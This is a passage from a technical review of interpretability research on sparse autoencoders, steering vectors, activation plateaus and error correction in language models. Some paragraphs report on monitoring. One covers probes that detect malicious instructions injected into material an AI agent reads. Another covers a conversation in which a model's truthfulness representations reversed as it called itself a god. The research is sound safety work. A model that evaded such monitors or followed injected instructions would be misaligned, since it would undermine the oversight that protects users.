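P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λ‖z₁‖₁) × … × exp(−λ‖z_T‖₁).

The prior has a separate factor for each token, so the coefficients at one token are independent of those at every other. The factors all have the same form, so neither the distribution of the coefficients nor that of the number of active directions changes with position. Under this prior, a text that has been about cosmology for the last hundred tokens is no more likely than any other text to be about cosmology at the next token.

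Other SAE designs imply the same independence but control sparsity differently. A TopK SAE uses exactly K directions for every token, while a BatchTopK SAE fixes only the average number per token over a batch, so it can use more directions for tokens that require more.

A fixed budget can cause what Lubana and colleagues call support switching, where the support is the set of directions an SAE uses for a given activation. Suppose an SAE can use only one direction at a time, while the activations for a group of similar contexts fill a small patch of a plane. One direction covers only a line through the patch, so the SAE has to use different directions for different parts of it. Two almost identical activations can then have no active directions in common.

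The same argument applies whenever activations vary locally in more than K dimensions. But the proof requires low reconstruction error, and the standard SAEs in the study left 21% to 40% of the variance unexplained. An SAE can also avoid switching by leaving out some of the local variation.

### Dictionaries that use earlier tokens

Lubana and colleagues propose splitting each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a new part. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, builds the predictable part with an attention layer and encodes the new part with a standard SAE, so the independence assumption applies only to the new part. On stories, web text and code, the method explained 73% to 79% of the variance, about the same as the best standard SAE.

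The benefit was in how the method organised the information. The researchers separated each story's activations into slowly and quickly changing parts, then scored from 0 to 1 how closely each method's coefficients matched the slow part. The predictable coefficients scored 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for standard SAEs. The predictable coefficients also grouped tokens by the events of a story, while standard SAEs mostly grouped them by word. The advantage may depend on layer depth. About 81% of the way through Llama, the predictable part no longer dominated, and the researchers suggest that standard SAEs may suit such layers.

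Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, made a smaller change. They reserved 20% of the dictionary for high-level features and added a contrastive loss, which rewards similar high-level coefficients on neighbouring tokens and penalises similar ones across different texts. Without that penalty, the SAE could satisfy the loss by keeping the coefficients constant everywhere.

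On Gemma-2-2B, the temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75% and 76% for two standard designs. Probes on a few of its features identified a question's subject much better than probes on standard SAE features, and identified parts of speech as well or nearly as well. In Pythia-160M, replacing the contrastive loss with a plain penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens made probes 7 percentage points less accurate at identifying the subject and 10 points less accurate at identifying which question a token came from.

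Not every high-level feature changes smoothly along a text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) notes that conceptual features often activate at scattered positions, so it trains its SAEs on the average activation of a whole passage. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) points out that temporal SAEs, like standard ones, still learn to reproduce the activations of individual tokens.

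*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) begins by measuring how long each feature of a standard SAE persists. After a feature becomes active, the paper projects later activations onto the feature's direction and measures how much of the initial rise remains. As a control, it repeats this on text that joins sentences from different documents, which keeps the grammar within sentences but removes the shared topic.

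The remaining rise shrank roughly as a power of the distance, with an exponent of 0.32 in real documents and about 0.9 in shuffled ones. At those rates, the rise after 64 tokens is 26% of its value after one token in real documents and about 2% in shuffled ones. Most of the long-range persistence therefore comes from the continuity of the document. The persistence also varied considerably from feature to feature.

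Their persistent SAE gives each feature its own memory. If a_t is the feature's new activity at token t, the decoder uses

h_t = κh_{t−1} + (1 − κ)a_t,

where training chooses κ, between 0 and 1, separately for each feature. Most features kept little: the median κ in Pythia-160M was about 0.13. One of the slowest features in Gemma-2-2B, for cosmology, had a κ of 0.92, so half of its stored value fades in about eight tokens. To stay high for a whole passage, such a feature has to become active again and again. Median persistence was higher in larger models, reaching 0.34 in Pythia-12B.

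Luo and colleagues compared this design with the simpler approach of averaging a trained standard SAE's coefficients over time. They joined exam questions from different subjects and trained probes to identify the current subject. The scores below are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores for 1% of features use the slowest features if the method learned κ for each feature, and random features otherwise.

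| Method, on Gemma-2-2B | Variance explained | Subject score, 1% of features | Subject score, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 73% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Standard SAE, averaged with κ = 0.9 | 25% | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Standard SAE, averaged with learned κ | 73% | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | 73% | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The persistent SAE concentrates information about the subject in a few features without losing reconstruction quality. Averaging a standard SAE's coefficients identifies the subject better when all features are available, but the averaged coefficients reconstruct individual activations badly.

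In a separate test, Luo and colleagues trained probes to detect malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent had read. They trained each probe at the token where the suspect passage ended and applied it up to 350 tokens later. Probes using standard SAE features detected the instructions well at first, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens. The slow features of the persistent SAE kept more of the signal, which is a practical reason to use them for monitoring that depends on earlier events in the text.

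Two papers also report different results for Temporal Feature Analysis. Luo and colleagues found that it explained 62% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B, while their own method explained 73% with about one-fifteenth as many parameters. Both methods used the same training data and the same number of active directions for new information. Lubana and colleagues trained on twice as many tokens and found no such deficit relative to standard SAEs, so the gap may depend on the training setup.

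### Whether the false prior matters

A defender of standard SAEs can reply that a false prior need not produce bad results, because the prior only adds a penalty and does not force the coefficients to be independent. If every activation in a French text contains the feature "is in French", a standard SAE can activate that feature at every token. It doesn't need earlier activations as input, because the transformer's attention blocks have already brought the context into the current one.

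The reconstruction results support this reply. Luo and colleagues tried to correct a standard SAE's reconstructions by adding its earlier coefficients, with one adjustable weight per feature. This removed at most 0.9% of the error, and less when the coefficients came from further back. The test was restrictive because an earlier feature could only add to its own direction. However, none of the more flexible methods reconstructed much better than standard SAEs either.

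The prior matters more for which features an SAE learns. As with "dog" and "terrier", two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well, and the penalty then determines which one the SAE learns. The standard penalty treats a feature that is active for 50 consecutive tokens the same as one that is active on 50 scattered tokens. Token order could help choose between such dictionaries, but standard training discards it. This fits the probing results, where standard SAEs contained much of the information about the subject but spread it over many features.

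The reply also does not justify using a fixed threshold. An SAE can reconstruct activations well at every position even if the noise in one of its coefficients grows along the text. A detector that applies a fixed threshold to that coefficient will then raise more false alarms at later positions.

### Changes between layers and between prompts

Statistics also change from layer to layer. The residual stream vector usually gets longer as blocks add their outputs. If the initial vector and 48 block outputs had length 1 and were perpendicular to each other, the final sum would have length 7. The vector grows faster when outputs point in similar directions and slower when they cancel earlier ones. If it doubles in length and nothing else changes, the noise doubles too, and a fixed threshold fails as it does when the noise doubles along a text.

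Dividing activations by their typical length at each layer corrects for this growth, but not for changes in direction. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) followed activations through a model with 12 blocks and tested how well a linear map plus a constant shift described each step. This left only 3% of the step unexplained for activations averaged over all positions with the same next token, but 17% for individual activations. A direction from one layer may therefore need to be mapped to another layer before it is used there, and a linear map is only approximate.

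Differences between prompts can be harder to correct, because the signal itself may change. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. Some training prompts told the model to give the opposite of its real answer, so that the probes would not simply track the answer the model was about to give.

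They then replayed a conversation in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The probe still ranked true answers above false ones for basic science questions, but it ranked false answers higher for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on those questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. Science fiction stories caused much smaller changes in the probe's readings, so the topic alone does not explain the reversal. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations follow the role the model is playing.

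Correcting the mean or the noise covariance for each position would not fix this probe, because the direction gave opposite readings for different questions at the same point in the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along a direction could have opposite effects at different points in some conversations, which is a problem for methods that add the same vector at every token. However, they tested few conversations, and the effect was weak in the smallest model, which had 4 billion parameters.

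## Additivity: what later layers do with an added vector

Under additivity, F(x + αv) = F(x) + α·g(v), so the later layers respond to an added vector in proportion to its strength and in the same way on every prompt. Additivity does not follow from the fact that transformer blocks only add to the residual stream, though researchers often defend the assumption this way.

### What the sum in the residual stream implies

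John Hewitt explains why in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the outputs of successive blocks. After L blocks, a token's activation x_L is its initial vector plus c₁ + … + c_L. If a researcher adds v after block q, the outputs up to c_q stay the same, but every later block reads an altered stream and produces a new output c′. The activation after block L becomes

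x_L + v + (c′_{q+1} − c_{q+1}) + … + (c′_L − c_L).

The vector v is still one term of the sum. The terms in brackets are the changes it causes in the later blocks' outputs. The architecture does not guarantee that these changes are small, proportional to v or the same for every prompt, and they could even cancel v. Hewitt traces them mainly to the nonlinear step in the MLP blocks and to normalisation, which rescales activations. Attention adds to them by drawing information from other tokens.

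He applies the same reasoning to a network without residual connections, where each layer replaces the previous vector. The final activation is still a sum of layer outputs with fixed weights: 1 for the last layer and 0 for every earlier one. Writing activations as such a sum therefore doesn't show that transformers are linear, because the same argument would imply that all neural networks are linear.

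Hewitt leaves open the possibility that steering works. Training with residual connections may favour functions for which added vectors have roughly additive effects, but only experiments can show whether it does. The only step he accepts as linear is the last one, from the final activation to the output scores.

Calculus also offers some support. If the network is smooth and α is small enough, then

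F(x + αv) ≈ F(x) + α·J(x)v,

where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of F's partial derivatives at x. The effects of small vectors therefore add up on any one prompt. But J depends on x, so an effect on one prompt need not carry over to another, and the formula does not say how small α has to be.

### Normalisation and steering strength

Most transformers normalise the activation before each block, in the simplest version by rescaling it to a fixed length. Suppose an activation has length 10 and a researcher adds a perpendicular vector of length 10. The sum has length √200 ≈ 14.1, so rescaling it to length 10 multiplies the reading along any direction perpendicular to the added vector by 0.71. The table gives the readings after rescaling, where 1 represents a length of 10.

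| Length of added vector | Reading along it, if additive | Actual reading along it | Factor for all perpendicular readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 5.00 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

Additivity holds almost exactly for a vector a tenth as long as the activation but is badly wrong for one of equal length. The effects of separate vectors don't add up either. Adding two perpendicular vectors of length 10 at once gives a reading of 0.58 for each, compared with 0.71 when either is added alone. Strong steering towards one concept therefore weakens the signals of all the others, even if all feature directions are perpendicular and don't interfere with each other.

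*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses what happens as the steering strength α grows without limit. Each block takes a normalised activation as input, so its output cannot exceed a fixed size however long the steering vector is. The later blocks' total response therefore stays bounded while αv keeps growing. The final normalisation removes the overall length, and the output scores approach those the model would compute from the normalised vector v alone, whatever the prompt. The assumption that the added vector simply persists through later layers is thus exact only in the limit where the prompt has no effect on the output.

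For moderate strengths, Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed an idealised model with no normalisation and no layers after the steered one. Its output scores are exactly additive, but its probabilities are not, because a softmax computes them by exponentiating the scores and dividing by the total. Suppose the candidates for the next word are "the", "happy" and "ecstatic", with scores of 4, 2 and 0, and each unit of strength adds 0, 2 and 3 to these scores. The probability of "happy" rises from 12% without steering to 42% at strength 1 and 47% at strength 2, then falls to 27% at strength 3 and 5% at strength 5, when "ecstatic" has 95%.

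They prove that as the steering strength α increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then falls. Only the tokens that gain most from the vector keep rising, and only those that gain least keep falling. The total probability of the target concept's words rises along an S-shaped curve. For small α, the model's loss on ordinary text grows in proportion to α², assuming that training has already minimized that loss. Halving a weak steering vector therefore halves its effect on each token's probability but cuts the increase in loss to a quarter.

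Experiments with twelve concepts on eleven language models broadly matched the predictions. As strength increased, token probabilities peaked and then fell. The loss rose as strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off, as the large-strength result predicts. The concept's frequency in the generated text mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except where the output became mostly punctuation.

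These curves are weak evidence that the scores respond additively, because the softmax produces peaks under many kinds of response. The theory also predicts, more specifically, that the tokens that take over at high strength are those whose likelihood increases most when a prompt contains the concept. This prediction held for steering at the last layer but generally failed at intermediate layers, as one would expect if later blocks change the vector's effect.

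### How the vector changes on its way through the layers

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the two contributions partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 and values reaching −0.4 for some pairs of layers. If both contributions have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the next layer cancels a fifth of what the previous one wrote. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show this opposition.

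The effect was absent early in training and developed later. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. An analysis of the Jacobian showed that the next layer completely cancelled one set of directions and reinforced a smaller set. Whether the next layer cancels or reinforces a steering vector should therefore depend on the vector's direction. The researchers suggest that this cancellation helps explain why steering often needs such large vectors, but they did not measure how much of a typical steering vector lies in the cancelled directions.

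In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven language models to report whether a concept vector had been added to their activations, and which concept it was. Each vector was the activation for a prompt such as "Tell me about London" minus the average activation for 152 neutral words. The researchers added it about two-thirds of the way through the layers, at the last token of the prompt. After training on 500 concepts, the best model detected 95.5% of additions for 121 new concepts, and no model reported an addition when its activations were unaltered.

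They expected this to work because they modeled detection as a matched filter, with v as the signal and the variation between prompts as Gaussian noise. The filter's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the strength α, so detection should improve quickly once α passes some threshold. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was 0% at strength 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

The threshold exists, but it is sharper than the Gaussian model predicts. With its two free parameters fitted to the last two rates, the model predicts about 29% detection at strength 0.5 and 11% false alarms with no vector, but both observed rates were zero. The fine-tuned network must suppress weak signals more strongly than a linear filter with a fixed threshold would.

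The second prediction was that detection depends on a vector's direction as well as its length. Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed concept vectors by ten methods and scaled them all to the same length. The model detected at least 64% of the vectors from each method whose directions were close to the training vectors (cosine of about 0.7 or more), and at most 9% from any other method. This supports some form of linear detector, but not the matched filter in particular. Per unit of length, the matched filter Σ⁻¹v responds most strongly to a vector along its own direction. Linear discriminant analysis estimates that direction, but the model detected only 9% of the vectors it produced. The estimates may have been poor because they used only 17 prompt templates per concept, but the result looks more like a plain projection onto the pattern.

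The researchers then measured how the vector's effect changes between layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B, where they added it, and layer 41, the last. They subtracted the activations of a normal run from those of a steered run. At layer 28, the differences for 18 new concepts had a cosine of about 0.2 with a shared "detection direction", and by layer 41 this had risen steadily to about 0.75. They tried to predict the difference at layer 41 from the original vector in three ways, fitting each on 140 concepts and testing it on 28 others:

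| Prediction of the change at the last layer | Cosine with the actual change |
|---|---|
| The same shift for every concept | 0.31 |
| The original vector, rescaled | 0.44 |
| An affine map (a matrix times the vector, plus a fixed shift) | 0.85 |

Squaring the cosines shows that rescaling accounts for about 19% of the change's squared length and the affine map for about 72%. An intervention confirmed that this difference affects whether the model reports a detection. With ordinary steering, the fine-tuned model reported a detection with probability 0.502. Adding the affine map's prediction at layer 41 gave nearly the same probability, 0.503, while adding the original vector there gave 0.326, slightly less than the 0.348 with no vector.

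This shows that the added vector does not simply persist, because later layers turn it into something else before it has its effect. It also supports a local linear account, in which one matrix describes that change for many different vectors. The original model had a similar map (cosine 0.79), so fine-tuning did not create this regularity, although the original map led to different directions.

The affine fit is limited evidence for additivity. Adding a zero vector changes nothing, but an affine map with a fixed nonzero shift predicts a change, so the map cannot hold at all strengths. The fit also does not test whether doubling α doubles the change, because it compares different concepts rather than different strengths. And 140 examples are too few to determine a full matrix at a width of 3,584, so the map describes only directions similar to those of the training concepts.

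### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, describe a range of disturbances that have hardly any effect downstream, whereas the local linear account predicts that small disturbances cause small, proportional changes. They rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 Small in random directions while keeping their length constant. The output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the activation by 68% of its length, but changed quickly beyond this "plateau". When they started from a random vector with the mean and covariance of real activations instead, the output changed immediately.

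Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the cause in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (2025). They gave GPT-2 Large two prompts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved that token's activation from its value in the first prompt to its value in the second. For some pairs, the output changed at a fairly constant rate. For others, it stayed close to the first prompt's output, then switched abruptly and stayed close to the second's.

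Each additional layer made the plateaus flatter and the switch sharper. When Shinkle and Heimersheim held the outputs of all MLP blocks fixed, the plateaus disappeared, while doing the same to the attention blocks made little difference. Plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without normalisation, so they don't require rescaling. The nonlinear step in the MLPs therefore seems the most likely of Hewitt's causes.

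The leading explanation comes from the theory of computation in superposition, in which a network computes new features while its existing features overlap. Interference gives every inactive feature a small false reading. If the next layer used all these readings, their errors would carry over to new features and grow from layer to layer. In what theorists call error correction, a layer prevents this by ignoring readings below a threshold, such as 0.5, which removes most of the interference before it can spread.

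Such thresholds would produce plateaus. At a width of 4,096, a random disturbance of length 1 changes a typical feature's reading by 1/64. Among 100,000 features, the largest increase is about 4.4/64, or 0.07. A disturbance in a random direction therefore must be about 15 times as long as one along a feature direction to push any inactive feature over the threshold. If the model corrects errors this way, activations should be more sensitive along feature directions than along others. Plateaus alone are weaker evidence of error correction because, as Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge, GPT-2 might behave strangely on activations that no text produces.

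If activations were only sparse sums of features, artificial sums should have plateaus too. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) by building activations from SAE directions. These synthetic activations behaved more like real ones when they imitated the statistics and geometry of real SAE features, but they still lacked plateaus. Either the SAE directions differ from the features GPT-2 uses, or real activations combine features in ways the imitation missed.

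### What to compare a disturbance with

A model's sensitivity to a direction means little without a baseline, and the choice of baseline has changed conclusions in this field. An early test on GPT-2 replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions. This changed the model's predictions much more than replacing the activations with random points at the same distance from the originals. Interpretability researchers concluded that SAE errors were "pathological", meaning that SAEs seemed to destroy the information the model relied on.

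The random points came from white noise, whereas real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose activations vary in only 100 of 1,000 directions, and later layers respond equally to those 100 and ignore the rest. A white disturbance has only a tenth of its squared length in those 100 directions. One with the same covariance as real activations lies entirely within them, so at equal length its squared effect is ten times as large. An SAE's error should resemble the second kind, since Engels and colleagues found that much of it is predictable from the activation.

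Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test on about two million tokens with coloured disturbances. They used the difference between two random vectors with the covariance of real activations, and the difference between two real activations from unrelated texts. Both changed the predictions about as much as the SAE errors did, so most of the apparent pathology came from treating coloured noise as white. The match was close in layer 6 for SAEs of varying sparsity, but other layers differed considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why.

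Lee and Heimersheim also found a flaw in the earlier report on plateaus. In that report, activations were more sensitive to being moved towards other real activations than to being moved in random directions. But moving an activation x a tenth of the way towards y gives 0.9x + 0.1y, which also weakens every feature of x by 10%. Directions that subtracted part of x had larger effects than directions that did not. Once they removed this subtraction, differences between real activations had almost the same effect as random vectors with matching covariance. Heimersheim then added a note to the earlier report saying he was less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

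### Whether the network favours feature directions

The evidence that error correction favours features therefore needed a better test. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, model the downstream response to a disturbance v as an increasing function of

Σᵢ wᵢ |fᵢ·v|^p,

where the f's are feature directions of length 1 and the weights wᵢ say how sensitive the network is to each. The exponent p decides whether a network can favour features.

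With p = 2, the sum equals vᵀAv for some symmetric d × d matrix A, which cannot single out more than d directions. In a plane, for example, A has three free numbers. Requiring a response of 1 along three directions 60 degrees apart fixes all three numbers, and A must then be the identity matrix, which gives a response of 1 in every direction. A higher power can avoid this limit. With p = 6 and equal weights, the sum is 1.03 along each of the three directions and 0.84 halfway between them.

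A linear response would also give an exponent of 2. If the layers after the disturbance acted as a fixed matrix J, the squared length of the change downstream would be vᵀJᵀJv, which is quadratic in v. An exponent above 2 is therefore evidence both for error correction and against local linearity for disturbances of that size.

To measure p, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B and recorded the change in the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short texts. They defined the edge of the plateau as the angle at which this change passed a set threshold, and compared the edge along two single directions with that along mixtures of the two. If the plateau has width 1 along each single direction, an even mixture reaches the edge at 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1 for p = 2 and approaches 1.41 as p grows without limit.

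The experiment tested three kinds of candidate feature direction: differences of means between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", the most active directions of an SAE, and directions an optimiser chose for their large downstream effect. The three controls were random directions, the directions in which activations vary most, and averages of differences between unrelated activations. The last is the strictest control because it is built the same way as a difference of means and has the same colour, but has no shared concept.

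| Directions | Mean exponent p (95% interval) | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Differences of means | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| SAE directions | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| Optimised for effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Differences of unrelated activations | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

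For differences of means, the average exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models from different families and across changes to the layers, texts and measures. It fell steadily towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the concepts. This is good evidence that networks treat some concept directions differently from mixtures of them, and matching the colour of the noise does not remove the difference.

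But the preference is slight when p = 2.4. With 100,000 random feature directions of equal weight at a width of 4,096, the sum in the formula above is then only about 18% larger along a feature than along a typical direction. When p = 4, it is 57 times as large along a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher than they measured, because their candidate directions only approximate the model's features. In a small network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them.

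The researchers offer other explanations for the plateaus. Training may have made the network robust for reasons unrelated to superposition, or later layers may push activations back towards a curved surface on which real activations lie. An exponent above 2 is also not enough to identify a feature. When the researchers searched for directions with the highest exponents, the directions they found did not otherwise behave like features.

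### Basins around real activations

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) maps larger regions of activation space. It moves activations around circles, keeping their length constant, and measures how far apart neighbouring points on each circle end up several layers later. The paper calls a region a basin if the layers push neighbouring points there together relative to the surrounding space. It uses circles partly because straight lines lead to very long activations, to which a layer that normalises its input only adds a constant. The same saturation makes strong steering erase the prompt.

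In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, two real activations from unrelated texts usually lay in separate basins with a barrier between them, while two Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations usually shared one basin. Barrier height alone distinguished real from Gaussian pairs with an AUC between 0.94 and 0.98. Synthetic activations also tended to shrink in layers where real ones grew, and they came to behave more like real ones as they passed through more layers, which is consistent with error correction.

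Together with the GPT-2 results, this shows a limit of the Gaussian noise model. The covariance of activations was enough to describe a typical disturbance, since Lee and Heimersheim found almost no difference between real and Gaussian directions. But it does not fully describe the activation being disturbed, because real activations have plateaus and barriers around them that Gaussian vectors with the same covariance lack.

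Finlayson and colleagues propose that steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from compliant answers fell into different basins along the refusal direction. Moving only the activation of an answer's first token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. On this view, adding a vector tends to change behavior abruptly rather than gradually, and the right strength depends on how far the activation is from the next basin.

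They tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese with a difference-of-means vector. Their method chose a separate strength for each token so that the activation landed at the deepest point of the neighbouring basin. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was Chinese, on 10,000 tokens from each source. They tuned the single fixed strength on Wikipedia text.

| Choice of strength | Wikipedia | General web text |
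|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, unscaled | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| One tuned strength for all tokens | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Deepest point of the next basin | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each token, found by search | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Judging by the gap between the second and last rows, using one strength for every activation loses about 11 percentage points on Wikipedia and 8 on general web text. Choosing the strength by basin recovered 1 of those points on Wikipedia and 3 on web text. The basins are therefore somewhat informative about the right strength, but a single well-tuned strength did nearly as well.

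## What steering methods assume

The most common steering method adds the same vector, the difference of means, to every activation. It involves five choices, each relying on an assumption about the activations or the later layers.

### The procedure

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how to build a steering vector for Llama 2 7B Chat from pairs of contrasting prompts. One dataset concerns short-sighted choices, such as taking 10 dollars now over 100 dollars in a week, with the options labelled A and B. Braun appends the short-sighted answer to one copy of each question and the patient answer to another. Topic and style are the same in both copies, so they cancel when one copy's activations are subtracted from the other's. The answer letter differs between the copies, so it cancels in the average over all pairs only if the short-sighted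 option is A as often as B. The method therefore relies on the independence assumption that nothing else varies with the concept.

Braun then records the activation at the answer letter and averages the differences over 250 pairs. Averaging assumes that the concept moves every activation the same way. Adding the resulting vector also assumes separability, meaning that moving along the vector doesn't change the readings of other features. For most datasets, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs, so more data of the same kind would hardly change the vector or correct any confound in it.

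The steered layer must be late enough that the model has already computed the concept and early enough that later layers can use it. Braun used layer 13, following earlier work. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests for steering methods, searches for a good layer and strength for each model. The search finds settings that work on the test questions, but using those settings on other prompts still relies on additivity.

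Using a single steering strength for all prompts also assumes additivity. That strength is hard to reuse at another layer because activations differ in length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the strength as a fraction of the current activation's length.

Finally, steering requires choosing token positions. Braun estimates the vector at the answer letter, where the model next predicts the closing bracket, but adds it at the end of test prompts that stop just before the letter. The method therefore assumes that the concept has the same direction at both positions, which is a form of stationarity. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes schedules that reduce this dependence by steering only the first few positions or gradually reducing the strength along the text.

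### Two arguments for a constant shift

Additivity is one possible justification for adding a constant vector. Another comes from optimal transport, which studies how to move one distribution onto another with the smallest average squared movement. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) explains that for two Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, the best map is a constant shift by the difference of means. If the shifted activations look just like real activations with the concept, later layers should treat them the same way, however nonlinear those layers are.

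This second argument doesn't assume additivity, but it does assume that the two conditions' distributions differ only in their means. It also applies only at strength 1, because a larger shift moves the activations past the distribution they should match.

Suppose the activations without a concept average −1 along some axis and those with it average +1. Both groups are Gaussian with the same standard deviation, and the midpoint is 0. A shift of 2 has these effects on the activations without the concept:

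| Standard deviation | Past the midpoint before the shift | Past the midpoint after it | Moved across by the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 38.3% |

In both rows, the shift makes the two distributions match perfectly. In the second row, 31% of the shifted activations are still below the midpoint because 31% of the activations with the concept are also below it. When the groups overlap this much, an activation's position along the axis is weak evidence of whether the concept is present, so changing that position may have little effect on the model's behaviour.

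### Why some steering vectors are unreliable

Braun tested the method on 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour or attitude, and measured the score of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the score of the other answer. Steering raised this difference on average but lowered it for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

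Datasets whose training activations had high separability and high agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Separability is the distance between the two means divided by the standard deviation along the line through them. It is 4 in the first row of the table above and 1 in the second. Agreement is the average cosine between the steering vector and the differences for individual pairs.

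Overlap between the groups cannot alone explain the wrong-way cases, because every activation in the worked example moves in the right direction. Under strict additivity, the vector would change the gap between the scores of A and B by the same amount on every question. If the matching answer is A half the time, a fixed push towards A helps on half of the questions and hurts on the rest. To do better, the later layers must combine the vector with the question, so that "prefer money now" favours whichever letter stands for money now. Success on this test is therefore evidence against strict additivity, while the datasets with 50% wrong-way cases behave as strict additivity predicts.

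Braun concludes that steering fails when no single direction represents the behaviour well. But a weak signal could more simply explain why the individual differences agree poorly with the steering vector, even if the concept is linear. In the least steerable datasets, the differences were on average more than four times as long as the vector, compared with about twice as long in the most steerable ones. If the differences within a dataset are equally long, their average cosine with the vector is one divided by this ratio, so below 0.25 in the least steerable datasets and about 0.5 in the most steerable. A perfectly linear concept would produce a cosine of 0.25 if each pair also differed by an unrelated component, such as the answer letter, about 3.9 times as long as the concept's own.

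High agreement among the differences is not enough for reliable steering. Braun tried seven ways of building the contrast, some of which replaced the appended answers with instructions to show or avoid the behaviour. With the instructions, the differences agreed much more closely, perhaps because every pair in a dataset contained the same ones. But no type of prompt clearly steered better than the others, and each moved between 29% and 43% of the questions the wrong way.

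The vectors from different prompt types worked about equally well on average, although the cosines between them were as low as 0.07. This is possible if each vector has a cosine of only 0.26 with a shared, effective direction and their remaining components are unrelated. Those components may still matter for individual questions, since two prompt types often succeeded on different questions.

Braun also checked whether other directions separated the groups. Linear discriminant analysis, which estimates the filter, found one that separated them completely, even in a poorly steerable dataset. But Braun tested it on the same 1,000 activations used to fit it, and in 4,096 dimensions a plane can split almost any 1,000 points into any two groups.

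All these results come from one model released in 2023. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested six newer models on 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. They defined the signal-to-noise ratio as the squared length of the difference between the two group means, divided by the total variance within the groups. This ratio had a correlation with steerability of 0.76 overall and 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer. Agreement correlated with steerability almost as strongly.

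To find out why, they built artificial activations by summing overlapping feature directions, with one known target. The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the difference of means recovered the target's direction (rank correlation 0.91). The ratio was only weakly related to the number of active features (−0.33) and unrelated to the largest overlap between directions. Because the target was linear by construction, noise alone can produce the link between a low ratio and a poor steering vector.

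Vector length may explain some of the correlation in real models. Bhattarai and Alhanai define steerability as the increase in the score difference per unit of strength, and one unit adds the whole difference of means. A longer vector therefore has a larger effect per unit, and its length also appears in the signal-to-noise ratio. This objection applies less to Braun's wrong-way percentages, because lengthening a small vector makes each effect larger without changing its sign.

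### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

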